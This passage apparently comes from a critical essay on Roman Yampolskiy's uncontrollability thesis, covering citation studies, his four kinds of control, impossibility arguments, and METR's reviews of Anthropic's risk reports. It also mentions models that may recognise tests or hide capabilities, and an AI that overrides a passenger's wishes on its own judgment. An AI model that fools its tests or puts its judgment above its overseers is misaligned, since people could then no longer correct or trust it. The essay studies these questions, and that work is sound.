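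Burden et al. could explain how the central ideas developed without mentioning Yampolskiy, whereas it would be hard to leave out Bostrom. The omission does not prove that Yampolskiy had no influence, since their history follows mainly two people through the 2000s.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They cite seven of Yampolskiy's works and include his failure timeline among 11 papers they chose as "highly influential" starting points. They also give three examples of papers that treat existential risk as a fundamental problem of AI safety, and all three are his. However, those papers belong to the smallest of their eight categories of risk, while the largest covers errors and unusual values in data.

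Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method probably helped him too. Besides searching databases, they used "snowball sampling", which means following citations from the starting papers to find more. The timeline cites several of Yampolskiy's other works, so self-citation may have brought some of them into the review. They also left out online forums such as Less Wrong, where many of his contemporaries published their ideas. Yampolskiy was easier to find because he wrote for journals and conferences.

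Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. In their short account of AI safety's origins, they name Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then Amodei and colleagues' list of concrete problems, but do not mention Yampolskiy.

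They do not publish a list of the authors in their network, but Yampolskiy is very probably not among them. DBLP records no papers by him in those years at any of the twelve conferences, which include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning meetings. He published at the smaller Artificial General Intelligence conference, in workshops and in a wide range of journals. A machine learning researcher who followed only the big conferences would rarely have come across his work.

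## The uncontrollability thesis and his distance from the laboratories

Yampolskiy's best-known argument, the uncontrollability thesis, is that people cannot keep full control of a superintelligence by any method. It separates him from most machine learning researchers, who try to make AI systems safer without first asking whether full control is possible. In 2011 he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove their own safety. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complained that the whole field assumed the control problem was solvable although nobody had shown this. He wrote that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it.

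His pessimism had been growing. In their 2013 paper, he and Fox treated Löb's theorem and similar obstacles as problems to work on. By 2018 he was writing that all the steps on the path to friendly AI were "simply impossible", a passage he quoted again in the journal version of the argument, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, combined the thesis with his papers on explanation, prediction and verification.

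In the journal version, Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself. He accepts that people can completely control simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program whose code a person can check.

### Four ways to stop a car

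Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without an order because it has determined that a workout would do them good.

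He argues that none of the four types of control keeps people both safe and in control. Explicit control is dangerous if it makes a car stop on a highway, and he also raises a logical objection to it, modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If an AI ordered to "Disobey!" obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order.

This paradox proves very little, because it shows only that no machine can obey every possible command, and nobody needs a machine that can. A car that answered "Disobey!" with an error message and stopped safely whenever a passenger asked would give people all the control they wanted.

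His case against delegated control is better. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy objects that the machine would then serve this improved humanity, whose wishes might horrify present humanity, such as a decision that nobody should have children. He compares people under such a machine to babies, who may be very well looked after but are not in charge.

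However, Yampolskiy claims that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. That is wrong, because such an adviser could still know things we don't. A doctor who shares her patient's wish to recover is useful because she knows more medicine.

He gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, though these are closest to what alignment researchers are trying to build. He calls them intermediates that trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He allows that a system at the right balance could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He has therefore argued only that nobody can have both perfect safety and perfect control with complete certainty. He counters that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible, but a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-two chance.

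### Prediction and explanation

Yampolskiy supports the thesis by claiming that people could know little about a superintelligence. He argues that it would be unpredictable because anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could also make them, and so would be just as intelligent. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that nobody could accurately predict its decisions.

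At most, Yampolskiy's proof rules out predicting every decision exactly, which control rarely requires. A beginner playing a top chess program cannot guess its next move but can be very confident that it will win and that it will move its bishops diagonally. Yampolskiy concedes that people might know the system's final goals and that statistical predictions could still do better than chance. For safety, people mainly need to predict whether the system will do something terrible, and his proof does not show that they can't.

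Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A large neural network's output can depend on billions of numbers. A complete list of them would be accurate but too long to understand, and any summary would leave something out. He adds that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that some possible minds have far more, so we could never fully understand those minds.

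Nobody fully understands a modern computer chip either, yet engineers control chips well enough with simplified descriptions. Incomplete explanations are more worrying if an AI system has a reason to mislead us, because the missing detail could be the important one. That worry again depends on Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments that the system would act as an opponent.

A more serious argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But a regulator only has to model what it is meant to hold steady, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without modeling the people in it.

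Yampolskiy collects further limits from 13 fields, including economics, physics and the search for aliens. One result concerns programs that classify people, for example as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Such a program cannot meet three common standards of fairness at once unless it makes no mistakes or the groups it compares repay at the same rate. This shows that a system cannot satisfy every reasonable demand, but people could still control a system that satisfied only some. He presents this evidence mostly as quotations, and admits he was "forced to cherry-pick quotes".

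### Programs built to be checked

His most rigorous evidence comes from theoretical computer science. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For example, a program could run a second program and hurt somebody if the second one ever stops. A perfect harm detector would have to determine whether the second program stops, which Turing's proof rules out. Rice's theorem extends the point to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

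These limits apply to a method that has to work on all possible programs. Engineers can still show that one program is safe, and they can choose to build only the kinds of program they know how to check. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to control an intelligent machine that somebody had handed to us. Fortunately, he added, people design the machine, so that is not the task.

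Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts it will help in practice. He pointed out that the machine learning conference NeurIPS attracted more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there perhaps 100, so only about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. If each of them were ten times as productive as anyone else, they would count as 1,000 researchers against 9,900 others, which would give them about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. He concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary AI" that nobody designed to be safe.

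A few companies train the most capable models, so attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI. A system also isn't a random program just because its makers ignored safety. More importantly, this reply is no longer a claim of impossibility but a prediction that people will not build a system they can check, and a law or more funding could change that. The prediction has held up better than the arithmetic behind it, because today's frontier models are enormous neural networks that nobody knows how to verify formally. Safety researchers at the companies that train them study the same kind of model.

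### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against declaring safe superintelligence impossible, because the claim covers every design people could ever think of and a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy quotes this warning, agrees with it, and promises the rigorous argument that such a claim requires. He concludes that the search for a safe design will fail because "no such design is possible". Yet near the start of the same paper, he writes that we do not know the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". His arguments support this cautious statement much better than they support his conclusion.

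Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and saw no strong evidence of impossibility. Christiano thought that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence about how hard alignment is. But he thought a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would make it easier for people to agree not to build dangerous systems. That is a good reason to work on the question, even if Yampolskiy hasn't settled it.

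Yampolskiy's main answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who say control is possible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) says developers should show that their systems are safe no matter what the systems learn or how long people use them. This is a sensible rule for companies, and regulators ask something similar of drug manufacturers. But it cannot settle whether control is possible in theory, because the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible.

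Yampolskiy also considers the possibility that, if he is right, safety research might be a waste of effort. He replies that whether the problem can be solved is still one of the most important open questions in AI safety, and that "not trying is the first step towards failure". Another objection is that theoretical limits may matter little in practice, and that publicising them could drive away funding and new researchers. He answers only that this is no argument against research on AI risk in general. In the same paper he introduces the term "AI safety skeptic" for somebody who, like him, accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is achievable.

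A year later he ended the journal version by calling for more safety research. He wrote that we may never reach perfect safety, but we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts. A researcher at a frontier laboratory could accept that without accepting the rest of the paper.

### What the laboratories measure

Alignment researchers at the laboratories train models, test how they behave, change the training and test again. Their conclusions are about particular models and usually allow for some chance of error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is typical, and makes its argument in numbered claims about what is likely. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models and with deliberately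 adversarial training. Anthropic also lists reasons why it might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal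 version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

The review fits one part of Yampolskiy's thesis. He argues that people can control systems less intelligent than themselves but will lose that ability as the systems overtake them. METR's reassurance rested mainly on what the models could not yet do, so it may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such automation is a step towards the self-improving systems that Yampolskiy has in mind.

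But weak evidence about one company's models does not show that control is impossible. Better tests or more reliable training could produce stronger evidence. Tests could also disprove Anthropic's claims, but not Yampolskiy's thesis. If METR had found the report completely convincing, he could have replied that the models were not superintelligent. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will "eventually fail in some way" and, as with his 2016 rule about AI failures, sets no deadline. Laboratory tests are therefore much more informative about present systems than his thesis is. His argument is most useful as a warning against extrapolating from present systems, since a system more intelligent than its testers might pass the same tests and still be dangerous.

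### How unusual his pessimism is

Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century at 99.9%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally thought the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger was agreeing with his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

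Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% covers a century, while Hubinger's minimum of 10% covers a decade. If the risk were the same every year, Yampolskiy's estimate would mean about 50% in each decade, and Hubinger's minimum would mean about 65% over a century. Humanity's chance of surviving the century would then be about 35% at Hubinger's minimum, compared with 0.1% on Yampolskiy's estimate. This comparison is rough because both figures are personal judgements and the real risk might be concentrated in a few years.

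Even a correct proof of uncontrollability would not justify a 99.9% probability of extinction. Somebody would also have to build a superintelligence, and it would have to kill everyone once people had lost control. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

He and Hubinger describe the current state of research in similar terms. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. In 2022 Yampolskiy wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had even an idea for a prototype that might work. They disagree about whether the problem can be solved at all, a possibility that Hubinger's "yet" leaves open.

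People can want AI development to stop without sharing Yampolskiy's estimate, because a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough if stopping is feasible. Krueger backs an indefinite moratorium, and in October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. Neither position requires the uncontrollability thesis. Yampolskiy's published proposals were milder than Krueger's. In 2021 Yampolskiy suggested a temporary moratorium on AGI research that would leave other AI research alone. The journal version recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. It also recommended investigating collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, each of which would be easier to control than a single general one.

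Many prominent people now share Yampolskiy's alarm. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, had signed a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work. Far fewer share his view that disaster is almost certain and control is impossible in principle.

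His audience has changed too. He appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, and on Joe Rogan's podcast and Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025. These shows reach a large general audience, few of whom would read a workshop paper. Yet when public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, the public was responding to people inside the industry. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the surge followed Coxon's resignation and how the heads of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

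Laboratory researchers have sometimes cited Yampolskiy's earlier work, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016. Direct replies to the uncontrollability thesis are harder to find, although he challenged the AI safety community to provide them. In the journal version, however, he thanks Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who went to work on safety at OpenAI later in 2022, for comments on a draft.

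Yampolskiy also thanks Rob Bensinger of MIRI for a list of reasons for pessimism, including that machine learning systems are opaque and that developers may have to get some parts right on the first attempt. Bensinger's argument that alignment looks very hard leaves researchers with problems to work on, but the uncontrollability thesis offers experimenters much less. Someone testing whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model already expects it to miss some cases and wants to know how many.
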